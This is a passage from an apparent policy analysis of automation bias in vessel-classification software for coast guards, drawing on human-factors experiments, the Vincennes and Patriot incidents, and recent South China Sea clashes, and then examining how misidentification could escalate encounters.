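So the aid raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 36 when it was wrong. Its users would be more accurate overall with it than without it as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five (9 / (9 + 36) = 0.2). This estimate is rough, since people would presumably trust an aid less if it failed that often. The hypothetical militia program described earlier would meet this threshold across all boats, because it classifies 90% of them correctly, but about two thirds of its alerts off a fishing port are wrong.

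Of the 18 students who made the mistake, seven skipped some of the gauges they needed. The other 11 opened every one but still missed the contradiction, which Manzey and his co-authors call "looking but not seeing". These 11 spent no longer on each gauge than they had during routine faults, while the students who caught the error slowed down.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that people both fail to monitor a machine and follow its bad advice because their attention is elsewhere. Both errors occur mostly when people are juggling several tasks. They affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure them.

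People also check less thoroughly when checking takes more work. The students opened about 98% of the necessary gauges when two were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but completed only 91% of the steps when checking also meant intervening in the system. Checking whether a trawler belongs to the militia takes far more effort than reading two gauges, so an officer has more reason to skip it.

An aid's record also affects how far people trust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In earlier experiments on the Berlin simulator, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and those who had never seen it fail checked it less.

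Operators need feedback to learn how often an automated system is wrong. In one simulator, a warning light stayed red if the repair was wrong. A watch officer who accepts a wrong militia label gets no such signal, and usually nobody finds out whether the boat was militia. Officers may therefore trust a classifier for years without learning its error rate.

### Tired operators

In a test by the Berlin laboratory, exhausted students were less likely to follow a computer's wrong diagnosis than students working by day. Each of the 32 students worked one session by day and one from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, so half the students saw it by day and half at night. Seven of the 16 who saw it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night.

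The tired students checked more of the necessary gauges (97% versus 92%) and took about three seconds longer. They seem to have known they were impaired and compensated for it. But they responded more slowly to a secondary task, and those with the most automated aid had more trouble when they had to work without it again.

The numbers are small, and one night without sleep differs from weeks of night watches. Still, the result makes it hard to blame automation bias on fatigue alone. A rested officer on a quiet afternoon may be more likely to follow a wrong label, while a tired one may check the label carefully but miss a radio call.

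### Ignoring alerts

The best figures on ignored alerts come from computer security and hospitals. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which network security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67% of the alerts and judged 83% to be false. If the neglected alerts were genuine as often as the rest, about 500 genuine alerts a day went unhandled (4,484 × 0.17 × 0.67 ≈ 511). Vectra sells threat-detection software, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

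One paper reports that 85 to 99.4% of hospital alarms are invalid and that an intensive-care nurse may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day. It cites evidence that nurses respond more slowly to real emergencies as a result.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one security center were linked to a true attack, compared with the 17% that Vectra's respondents did not consider false. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a genuine alert, since an alert can correctly report odd behavior that no attacker caused.

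Militia alerts have the same ambiguity. A boat whose crew is enrolled in the militia may lie at anchor for months, and an alert about it is accurate that whole time but almost never useful. Officers would soon learn to ignore such alerts, much as they would false ones.

Ignoring an alert is often reasonable. Security analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that ordinary local behavior explains, and an officer near a fishing port could sensibly do the same with alerts about dark vessels. The danger is that a boat on a state task can trigger the same type of alert. A rival could make this worse by broadcasting phantom ships to create false alarms at will.

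### How the wording of a label affects trust

An officer's trust also depends on how the software is described. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The adviser was right or wrong at random.

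People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. They were 1.7 points more likely to change it if the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" than if it was "still undergoing testing". Familiarity with AI had a larger effect. The chance of changing an answer was 19% among the people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% among those in the middle and fell to 22% among the most familiar.

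If coast guard staff follow the same curve, a short vendor course could leave them at its peak, knowing enough to trust the tool but not enough to question its advice. However, the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training. Switching in response to advice is also not always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the earlier sample. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had set the advice to be right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the description was no guide to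 accuracy. A coast guard buying software should expect a vendor's assurances about testing to have a similar effect on its officers.

The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public. They followed it in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public, but both percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the paper's model. Military training may explain the gap, but the public took the test three years before the cadets, in 2022, when people had seen much less of AI.

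The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than blind trust. This figure is doubtful. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can be inferred only when a person's first judgment differs from the advice. The paper reporting the 45% figure describes a filter for such cases, but its tally of 516 trials doesn't fit one. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, gives about 524 trials before filtering and about half as many after. Many of the "rejections" were probably cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed.

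Nobody appears to have tested how operators react to the word "militia". The word looks like a description of a boat but includes a judgment about who controls it. "Trawler, 52 meters, at anchor for nine days, no AIS" gives an officer the observations and leaves that judgment to the officer.

### Sorting ships in a simulator

The experiment closest to a coast guard's work did not use AI. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026), 35 people, nearly all students, classified vessels on a simulated surveillance screen as friendly, uncertain or suspect. Each 12-minute scenario contained 30 vessels, each with seven features, such as whether its AIS was on and whether there was intelligence about it. A vessel with up to two suspicious features was friendly, one with three or four was uncertain, and one with five or more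 was suspect. Participants had to remember this rule, and the features changed during the scenario.

Participants classified about 81% of the vessels correctly, and when they were wrong, they tended to choose the less threatening category. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right 93 to 96% of the time, but they gave 25 to 40% of the truly suspect vessels a milder label. Some of these vessels may have become suspicious after the participant last looked.

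The students tended to pass over suspect vessels, which runs against the fear that people monitoring many ships will mistake harmless ones for threats. But they were in a laboratory, where they had no reason to fear an ambush and faced no consequences for missing one. The scenarios provide a baseline for a later test with an AI aid that estimates its own reliability. If people already tend to pass over suspect vessels, an aid that fails to flag one could reinforce that tendency.

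In another laboratory task, an imperfect aid highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile. People often followed the aid and became faster and more accurate, though they still missed hostile ships. Explaining why the aid had highlighted a ship made little difference.

### The Vincennes, Patriot and Aegis

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles. The crew had reported a military aircraft descending toward them, but it was an airliner climbing after takeoff from Bandar Abbas airport.

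Aegis had tracked Iran Air Flight 655 correctly. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that the crew was mistaken about the plane on several points. The first public account was also wrong, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares it with the inquiry's findings. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the plane was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, inside the corridor.

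According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the wrong label spread by voice as *Vincennes* crew members kept reporting a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the data tapes show the airliner sending a different code throughout. The crew of another American warship, the *Sides*, judged the plane non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. The Iran Chamber Society is not a neutral source, but its account of the airliner's climb agrees with the American inquiry.

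The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat, according to the inquiry's finding quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The inquiry suggested that "stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the case as one in which a crew rejected a computer's correct output. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. Their account fits the evidence better, and the error it describes resembles that of the Berlin students who opened the right gauges but missed what they showed.

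The case is also a poor test of the computer's role, because many other things could have influenced the decision to fire. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says the ship had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because of its captain's aggressive handling. A calmer captain might have held fire given the same information.

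CSET compares Aegis with the US Army's Patriot, a missile defense system with very similar automatic functions. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could fail. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default and its training emphasized rote drills, so operators learned to trust the system "without question". In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to approve the shot, and someone did.

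The comparison is good evidence that requiring human approval does not guarantee human judgment. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer, because it covers only a handful of accidents 15 years apart and omits the number of engagements each system handled correctly. The worst accident also happened under the Navy's approach.

According to a 1991 Navy training manual, if time is short and an aircraft doesn't return the right identification signal, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Applying this rule to AIS in the Spratlys would be dangerous because a coast guard would have to treat most bancas as hostile.

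### How far the evidence applies to coast guards

No published experiment appears to test how serving coast guard officers respond to a vessel classifier's mistakes. Engineers have worked with US Coast Guard watchstanders to design explanations for AI tools, but such design work does not measure how often watchstanders follow a tool when it is wrong. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed maritime professionals about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. They valued the support but worried about its reliability, over-reliance and loss of expertise, though people with these worries may still rely on it too much.

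A project described in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, may provide a better test. It will put maritime officers in a realistic bridge simulator and have the ship's automation make a deliberately flawed decision. Some participants will get training in when to trust the automation.

Until there are results, the general pattern probably carries over to coast guards better than the percentages do. It has been found in pilots as well as students. In a 2001 experiment that Manzey and his co-authors describe, pilots given wrong advice about ice on their aircraft did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the plane contradicted the advice.

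The percentages depend on experimental conditions that differ from those at sea. Participants in the aircraft experiments could check the answer against a guide in seconds, while an officer may have no way to check a militia label. But an officer watching an anchored trawler can wait hours for another image or ask a colleague. The time pressure is comparable only when a boat is closing on a supply run.

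There is also almost no evidence on errors of omission, where an operator misses a problem because the computer did not flag it. The Berlin aid always raised an alarm when something broke, and the aircraft experiments gave advice to everyone who could change an answer. The West Point paper acknowledges that its design could not test omissions. For a coast guard watching reefs where most boats are militia, the boats the computer does not flag may be the larger problem.

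### Remedies

Asking officers to classify a boat before they see the program's label should keep the label from steering what they look for. Everyone in the aircraft experiments judged first, and wrong advice swayed them much less often than it swayed the Berlin students, who saw the diagnosis together with the alarm. But the tasks are too different to attribute this to the order, and none of these experiments compared judging first with seeing the advice first on the same task. Judging first also takes time, so an officer could not do it for hundreds of boats, but could for the few that might lead to a patrol.

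Showing operators the raw evidence is necessary but not enough, as the 11 students who opened every gauge show. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which the most effective designs made people verify the output for themselves, while simplistic explanations could increase misplaced trust. A form could require an officer to enter the boat's length, its days at anchor and whether its fishing gear was out before accepting the label. Having to write these details down makes them harder to overlook, but nobody has measured how much this would help with vessels.

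Evidence is mixed on whether people make better decisions when a system shows its uncertainty. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers on questions where confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. In a laboratory test of displayed confidence levels, people relied less on advice marked as low-confidence, but they took longer and did no better overall.

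It would make sense for a vessel classifier to show separate confidence levels for "trawler" and "militia", since the evidence for them differs so much. The militia figure would still be hard to trust, because a confidence of 70% is meaningful only if about 70% of the boats given that score turn out to be militia, and nobody has a reliable list to check that against.

Testing operators with known cases is the best-supported measure, although the evidence is indirect. In the Berlin experiments, one failure changed people's behavior more than a run of correct advice did, and those who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more carefully. A coast guard could give operators similar experience by adding recorded tracks of known vessels to the queue, some with wrong labels and some with none. This would also provide the feedback that real militia alerts lack, and it would be the simplest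 way to measure errors of omission.

Assessing one officer takes many planted errors, since someone who catches all 30 in a test could still follow as many as about 10% of wrong labels. Where militia boats are common, reviewing ten random unflagged boats a day also helps. With the hypothetical program's error rates, this would find about two militia boats a day in a fleet like Guangdong's, but only one every two or three weeks off a fishing port. Planted alerts also need a hidden mark that stops them at the watch desk, so that no cutter is sent to investigate one.

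## How a wrong identification can worsen an encounter

A wrong identification does harm only when someone acts on it. A coast guard might chase a fishing crew, send too small a boat to meet a militia trawler, publicly accuse another government, or rush several ships to the same spot. Any of these responses could worsen an encounter, but the evidence that they have done so is uneven.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

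Escalation is a rise in the force or pressure that rivals use against each other, and analysts sort it by intent. In deliberate escalation, a government or captain chooses to raise the pressure and expects the other side to notice, for example by firing a water cannon after radio warnings. In inadvertent escalation, someone acts on purpose without realizing that the other side will see the act as an escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody intended, such as a collision.

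Inadvertent escalation is hard to foresee in the gray zone. In *Caught in the Undertow*, a study of uncrewed vessels, Baker (2025) argues that states do not clearly agree on what is acceptable at sea in peacetime, so an encounter may "unexpectedly ignite" if one side misjudges which tools the other is willing to use.

A classification error can directly cause inadvertent escalation. A captain who boards a supposed militia boat thinks he is confronting an arm of the state, but if the crew are fishermen, their government sees armed officers seizing its citizens. An error can also make accidents more likely by bringing ships close together unnecessarily, and it can provide a pretext for deliberate escalation.

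### A harmless boat is intercepted

On February 14, 2024, a Taiwanese coast guard boat chased a Chinese motorboat near Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese-held islands a few kilometers from the Chinese city of Xiamen. The boats collided and the motorboat capsized. All four people aboard fell into the water, and two died.

The motorboat was hard to identify even up close because it was what Taiwan calls a "three no's" boat, with no name, home port or ship's certificate. There is no report that software played any part.

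A correct label might not have prevented the chase at Kinmen. The boat was in waters where Taiwan bans Chinese vessels, and the Taiwanese coast guard may search and seize an intruding boat there regardless of who is aboard. The incident is therefore good evidence that intercepting an unidentified small boat can kill people, but weak evidence that misidentifying one leads to a chase.

The dispute grew quickly. Taiwan's coast guard first said the boat had capsized while zigzagging to avoid inspection, and did not mention a collision. Beijing declared on February 17 that there were no prohibited or restricted waters around Kinmen, and Chinese officers boarded a Taiwanese tourist boat there on February 19. Taiwan's coast guard acknowledged only afterward that the two boats in the chase had made contact several times, and it had no video. In July the two sides agreed on compensation, and the head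 of Taiwan's coast guard apologized to the families, including for the failure to record evidence. Prosecutors did not charge the crew.

Chinese patrols continued after the settlement. O'Neil and Shats count four regular two-hour patrols a month in Kinmen's restricted waters. The China Coast Guard says in *Fujian Coast Guard Conducts Routine Law-enforcement Patrols in the Waters near Kinmen* (2026) that the patrols protect fishermen from both sides of the strait, but neither government has reported a patrol enforcing any law against a civilian boat. On August 19, 2026, four Chinese cutters entered the restricted waters, and Taiwan sent four boats to shadow them one to one for two hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國海警侵門踏戶* (SETN, 2026).

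The deaths were accidental, but Beijing chose to start the patrols and may not have needed the accident to do so. Regular Chinese patrols around Pratas, another Taiwanese-held island, began after Taiwan's coast guard expelled a large Chinese fishing fleet in February and March 2025, without a comparable accident. O'Neil and Shats suggest that disguised fishing boats could serve as a "tripwire", giving Beijing a reason to claim that it is defending its citizens. If so, a coast guard that intercepts more boats gives Beijing more opportunities to make that claim, whether or not it has identified the boats correctly.

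Taiwan expelled 1,135 Chinese fishing boats from its waters in 2024, so even a rare kind of accident can be expected to happen eventually. Software could raise the number of interceptions considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that one interception in 1,000 is fatal. A coast guard that intercepted ten boats a day on a program's advice would expect three or four fatal interceptions a year (10 × 365 / 1,000 ≈ 3.7). Off a fishing port, about two thirds of the alerts from the hypothetical militia program described earlier are wrong, so two or three of those fatal interceptions would involve ordinary fishing crews.

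### A state vessel is taken for a fishing boat

Mistaking a militia boat for an ordinary fishing boat matters most where militia boats are common. With the same program's error rates, about 23% of the boats not flagged as militia in a fleet like Guangdong's would be militia, so a small patrol boat sent to inspect a trawler from this group for illegal fishing would meet a militia vessel almost one time in four.

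If a classifier labels a Chinese maritime militia vessel as an ordinary fishing boat, a patrol ship sent to inspect it might arrive with too few people to board safely, no second ship nearby and no camera running. A surprised captain could call in more ships or use force sooner than one who had expected trouble. The militia crew might also mistake a routine fisheries inspection for a challenge to the Chinese state.

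No well-documented clash appears to have started with a wrong identification. In 2023, a Chinese cutter following a Philippine ship began broadcasting a fishing boat's name, but it was already in view of the Philippine ship.

On May 27, 2026, the Chinese cutter 21563 met the Philippine fisheries ship *Datu Pagbuaya* near Scarborough Shoal. AMTI reports that satellite images showed more ships there than AIS did. Someone on shore who relied on AIS would have underestimated how many ships the crew faced. The crew could presumably see the others by eye or on radar, so headquarters would have been more surprised than the crew.

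Small boats are a more plausible source of surprise. O'Neil and Shats describe large Chinese fishing vessels that act as motherships, launching several small boats without AIS. Satellite radar misses most boats that small, so a program could classify the mothership correctly and still give no warning of the boats it carries.

### A quick accusation leaves less room to retreat

Leaders who take a position in public usually lose political support at home if they abandon it. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. It can make a threat more believable, but it also makes a mistake harder to correct. A coast guard that publishes an automated alert within minutes commits its government to the alert before anyone has checked it.

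The Kinmen case shows the danger, although a person, not a program, made the hasty statement. Taiwan's coast guard left the collision out of its first account and had to change that account within a week, while Beijing was already using the deaths to challenge Taiwan's control of the waters. Philippine officials took a similar risk in 2024, when they blamed China's coast guard for a false cutter signal near three dredgers without proof of who had sent it.

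In September 2026, Manila accused the survey ship *Jia Hai Ke 7*, partly on the basis of tracking data, of broadcasting false positions off the Batanes islands. The Philippine Coast Guard also raised "serious concerns" about the security of undersea cables, gCaptain reports. Three days later, the Philippine ship *Teresa Magbanua* came within 50 yards (46 meters) of the survey ship while a Chinese cutter tried to fend it off, according to The Maritime Executive. The survey ship left its position but stayed in the area.

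The ship's reported position off Papua New Guinea was in doubt, but its identity never was. After accusing the ship of hiding near cables, the Philippines would have found it awkward to leave the ship alone. But the approach might have happened anyway, since the Philippines also objected to the ship's loitering.

A second case two months later suggests that the spoofing charge made little difference. On November 28, a Philippine aircraft challenged the Chinese research ship *Tan Suo Er Hao* about 49 nautical miles northwest of Burgos, Ilocos Norte. Reuters' *Philippines challenges Chinese vessel over ‘illegal’ survey off northern province* (2026) reports that the ship did not answer several radio calls and that Manila sent a patrol vessel. Manila complained that the ship had no research permit, and the report mentions no false signals. On December 5, a Chinese cutter fired its water cannon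 at the patrol vessel, again the *Teresa Magbanua*, so this encounter ended worse than the one off Batanes.

On December 5, both sides knew whom they were dealing with but described their location differently. A program that correctly identified every ship would not have settled whose law applied. Bloomberg's *China Fires Water Cannon At Philippine Vessel In South China Sea* (2026) relays the Chinese coast guard's account of a Philippine ship, number 9701, approaching a survey east of Dongsha, the Chinese name for Pratas. The Philippine account places the survey more than 100 nautical miles off Ilocos Norte, in the Philippine EEZ. Both descriptions can fit the same area. In China Daily's *China Coast Guard takes steps after Philippine vessel disrupts marine survey operations* (2026), a spokesman cites China's Coast Guard Law as the basis for using "navigation controls" and water cannon.

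A government can sometimes back down after a public accusation. On May 25, 2026, a six-meter-square floating platform appeared inside Scarborough Shoal's lagoon. Philippine officials feared it might be the start of an artificial island, and Manila protested publicly. Chinese officials called it a temporary research facility, and by June 17 it was gone. China may have removed it because of the protest or because the research was finished. The official explanation allowed Beijing to withdraw it without conceding anything.

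Governments can also keep their options open by saying little. China did not acknowledge any deaths after two of its ships collided near Scarborough in August 2025. A year later, the parent force of its coast guard honored two crew members who had died that day as "martyrs". The silence may have made it easier for Beijing not to retaliate, though there is no direct evidence that Beijing stayed silent for this reason.

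### Faster alerts bring more ships together

AMTI's patrol figures, which count the ship-days visible on AIS, show how often ships now meet near Scarborough.

| Period | Chinese coast guard ship-days |
|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 516 |
| All of 2025 | 1,099 |
| First half of 2026 | 933 |

Chinese ships averaged 90 ship-days a month in the first half of 2025 and 156 in the first half of 2026, with a peak of 216 in May. Philippine coast guard and fisheries ships averaged 43 ship-days a month, up from 30. AMTI recorded an interaction between the two sides on 112 of the 181 days in the first half of 2026.

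Encounters can grow faster than either fleet, so a modest increase in patrols on both sides can produce many more of them. If ships moved at random, the number of encounters would rise with the product of the two sides' presence. That product went from 90 × 30 = 2,700 to 156 × 43 = 6,708, about two and a half times as large. This is only a rough guide, because real ships do not move at random and the Chinese cutters position themselves to intercept.

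The collision of August 11, 2025, shows what can go wrong when several ships converge. The Chinese cutter 3104 had used its water cannon and was chasing the Philippine coast guard ship *Suluan*, which was helping escort a supply ship to Filipino fishing boats near Scarborough. According to The Maritime Executive's *After One Year, China Acknowledges Fatal South China Sea Collision*, the Chinese destroyer *Guilin* then tried to cut off the *Suluan* by crossing at high speed from the *Suluan*'s right. The *Suluan* accelerated away, and the cutter hit the destroyer, crushing about 30 feet (9 meters) of its own bow.

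The Chinese crews pursued the *Suluan* deliberately but presumably did not mean to hit each other. Nobody misidentified a ship, and there is no report that software was involved. A third ship added a danger that neither side seems to have planned for. A system that alerted every nearby ship at once could crowd ships together like this more often, even if each alert were correct.

Early warning can also give people more time. On June 11, 2026, Taiwan's coast guard detected two Chinese government vessels approaching Taiping Island, the largest of the Spratlys, at 7:25 a.m. The vessels entered restricted waters at 8:28 and prohibited waters three minutes later, so the coast guard had about an hour for radio warnings. Taiwanese ships shadowed them from only 185 meters away, and the Chinese vessels twice changed course sharply before leaving at 8:43. This Taiwanese account appears in CIL's *South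 China Sea News No. 153* (2026), a chronology from a Singapore research center.

The hour did not prevent a close encounter, but it spared Taiwan's crews from having to improvise when the ships arrived. A faster alert would leave less time for questions only if coast guards used it to send ships sooner instead of checking first. A government can also choose not to respond to every alert. Since March 2021, Taiwan has no longer sent fighter jets after every Chinese aircraft that enters its air defense zone. But O'Neil and Shats worry that constant intrusions could similarly make its coast guard less willing to respond.

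### Most clashes involve ships that know each other

The best argument against worrying about classification errors is that recent clashes have mostly involved deliberate acts between identified ships. Three confrontations occurred in the week of July 20, 2026. *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal* (Dang, 2026) reports that men on a Chinese speedboat and a Philippine dinghy came to blows at the shoal on July 20.

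On July 23, a Chinese cutter near Scarborough fired its water cannon at a Philippine fisheries ship, making what Manila called an indirect hit. The Straits Times' *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026) also includes the Chinese coast guard's statement that it tracked and intercepted two Philippine vessels that had "intruded". The next day, Chinese ships fired water cannon at two fisheries vessels, according to ABC News' *China forces fire water cannon at Philippine ships in South China Sea* (2026). A CNN crew aboard a Philippine vessel in that day's confrontation gives its account in Watson, Wright and colleagues' *Chinese ship shoots water cannon at Philippine vessel with CNN crew* (2026).

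| Event | Was a vessel's identity in doubt? | Reported role of software |
|---|---|---|
| Kinmen, February 2024: fatal pursuit | Yes, the boat was unmarked | None |
| Scarborough, August 2025: Chinese ships collide | No | None |
| Taiping, June 2026: Chinese government ships enter prohibited waters | No | None |
| Second Thomas, July 2026: crews fight | No | None |
| Scarborough, July 2026: water cannon on two days | No | None |
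| Batanes, September–October 2026: approach to within 50 yards | No, but its reported position was | Tracking data supported the spoofing charge |
| Off Ilocos Norte, December 2026: water cannon | No | None |

Chinese crews hardly need a classifier to recognize the *Teresa Magbanua*, which took part in the search for the false cutter signal in 2024, the escort in August 2025 and the two confrontations over survey ships in 2026.

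The record probably understates the problem. Governments film and publicize clashes between official ships, but a coast guard that wrongly stops a fishing boat and releases it an hour later has little reason to announce it. Officials also rarely describe what their screens showed before they sent a ship. The table is therefore good evidence that prominent clashes do not depend on misidentification, but weaker evidence that misidentification is rare. It also covers a period when AI was not yet routine at sea, according to the survey of Southeast Asian agencies.

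Better identification might even calm disputes. *Deterring Maritime Gray Zone Aggression Ethically with Emerging Technologies* (Ang, 2019), written for the US Naval War College while Ang was an officer in Singapore's navy, argues that a state using fishing boats for coercion can deny responsibility. The defender hesitates to respond firmly for fear of escalating the dispute, so the aggressor gains a little ground each time. Ang argues that technology that reveals who is behind the boats and makes the coercion harder to carry out would force the aggressor to stop or escalate openly, shifting "the burden of escalation" back to the aggressor.

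Surveillance can remove surprise without this larger strategy. If a satellite image shows that a silent vessel is an ordinary trawler, no patrol has to approach it. If the image shows four cutters behind the nearest one, a captain can stay away or bring witnesses.

Ang's argument depends on the identification being right and other governments believing it. Beijing rejects the militia label even for extensively documented boats, so a foreign program's output is unlikely to persuade it. Ang also warns that a defender that appears to abuse new technology could damage the legal order it hopes to protect.

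Ang sees ambiguity about a vessel's status as a cover for aggression, but it can also help both governments avoid escalating. If nobody can prove that a trawler works for the state, a government can treat a collision with it as a fishing accident. Software that publicly labels the trawler as militia makes that excuse harder to use. Whether this is good depends on whether the exposed side would then back down or escalate. Many of the clashes since 2025 happened in front of cameras, which suggests that exposure alone does not make Beijing back down.

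### Wargames and research on AI

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame set in East Asia in which both sides relied heavily on AI and autonomous forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This was only one game, and it involved military forces that act with little human input. A vessel classifier only advises people, so the result matters here mainly if coast guards begin to dispatch ships or drones automatically.

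Researchers have also studied how AI affects strategic stability between nuclear powers. A relationship is strategically stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, sets out arguments for and against the view that AI weakens this stability. Among the risks, AI could make an adversary's hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, which might tempt the adversary to use them early. It could also speed up events until leaders rely on quick, intuitive judgments and defer to the machine.

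The standard cautionary example is a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a fault instead of an attack. The system did not use machine learning, but according to the article, overconfidence in a modern machine-learning system could make an officer less likely to doubt its warnings.

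The opposing argument is that uncertainty about AI may make armed forces more careful, because they want systems that work, they test them, and their leaders dislike giving up control over a decision to escalate. The article suggests that people may at first expect too much of a system and follow its mistakes, then reject good advice once it has become better than they believe. It also argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI, but acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test these claims.

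The concerns about speed and misplaced trust apply to coast guards, but the nuclear part of this argument does not, since a wrongly labeled trawler does not threaten anyone's ability to retaliate. The reassuring argument is weaker at sea. Militaries are careful with nuclear warning systems because one mistake could be catastrophic, while a coast guard that buys a vessel classifier has less reason to be careful because most of its errors will only waste a trip. An outnumbered coast guard may also feel more pressure to trust software that helps it decide where to send its few ships.

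### When the US–Philippine defense treaty would apply

Under the 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty, the United States and the Philippines each agreed to act against an armed attack on the other in the Pacific. The treaty covers attacks on either country's territory, armed forces, aircraft and public vessels, including coast guard ships. Each country acts "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so Washington's response could be anything from a diplomatic statement to military force.

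The treaty does not define an armed attack. In practice, the two governments have treated water cannon, blocking and even ramming as falling short of one. In June 2024, Chinese crews with bladed weapons confronted Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. Manila still declined to call it an armed attack. After the water cannon incident in December 2026, the US ambassador condemned "a clear threat to safety of life at sea" (ABC News, *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon*, 2026), but Washington did not invoke the treaty.

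A wrong identification could escalate a dispute if it led to a death. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in May 2024 that killing a Filipino through a willful act would come very close to an act of war. "Willful" excludes a pure accident, but it is unclear how the word would apply to a mistaken identification. For example, a Chinese captain might deliberately ram a boat that his software had labeled a spy vessel and kill the Filipino fishermen aboard. The ramming would be willful, but the captain would have been wrong about whom he was attacking.

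The boat's legal status also matters. An attack on a private fishing boat would not clearly trigger the treaty, whatever the political pressure, because the boat is not a public vessel. A wooden supply boat carrying Philippine sailors may look much the same on radar, but an armed attack on it would be an attack on the armed forces. If a Chinese program labeled the supply boat "fishing," a cutter's crew could underestimate the consequences of using force and inadvertently escalate the encounter to the treaty's threshold.

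Washington and Manila would have to judge the captain's intent quickly, probably from video and radio recordings. Beijing might say its crew had made a mistake, but it would have to reveal how its surveillance works to prove it. If Manila had already called the ramming deliberate, accepting that explanation would hurt it politically, even if the explanation were true.

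## Deciding when an alert justifies action

On December 30, 2025, the Philippine Coast Guard learned through Canada's Dark Vessel Detection system that a Chinese research ship, the *Tan Suo Er Hao*, was off Cagayan province. Argosino (2025), in *PH aircraft challenges Chinese vessel off Cagayan*, puts it about 19 nautical miles from the coast. The coast guard's commandant, Admiral Ronnie Gil Gavan, sent a patrol plane to identify the ship and check whether it was doing research without Philippine consent. The crew found it heading east, about 56 nautical miles from Santa Ana, and radioed it several times but got no reply. According to Manila Bulletin's *PCG challenges Chinese research vessel detected near Cagayan's coast* (2025), the coast guard's spokesperson said that research without Philippine consent would break the law, but he did not say that the ship was doing any.

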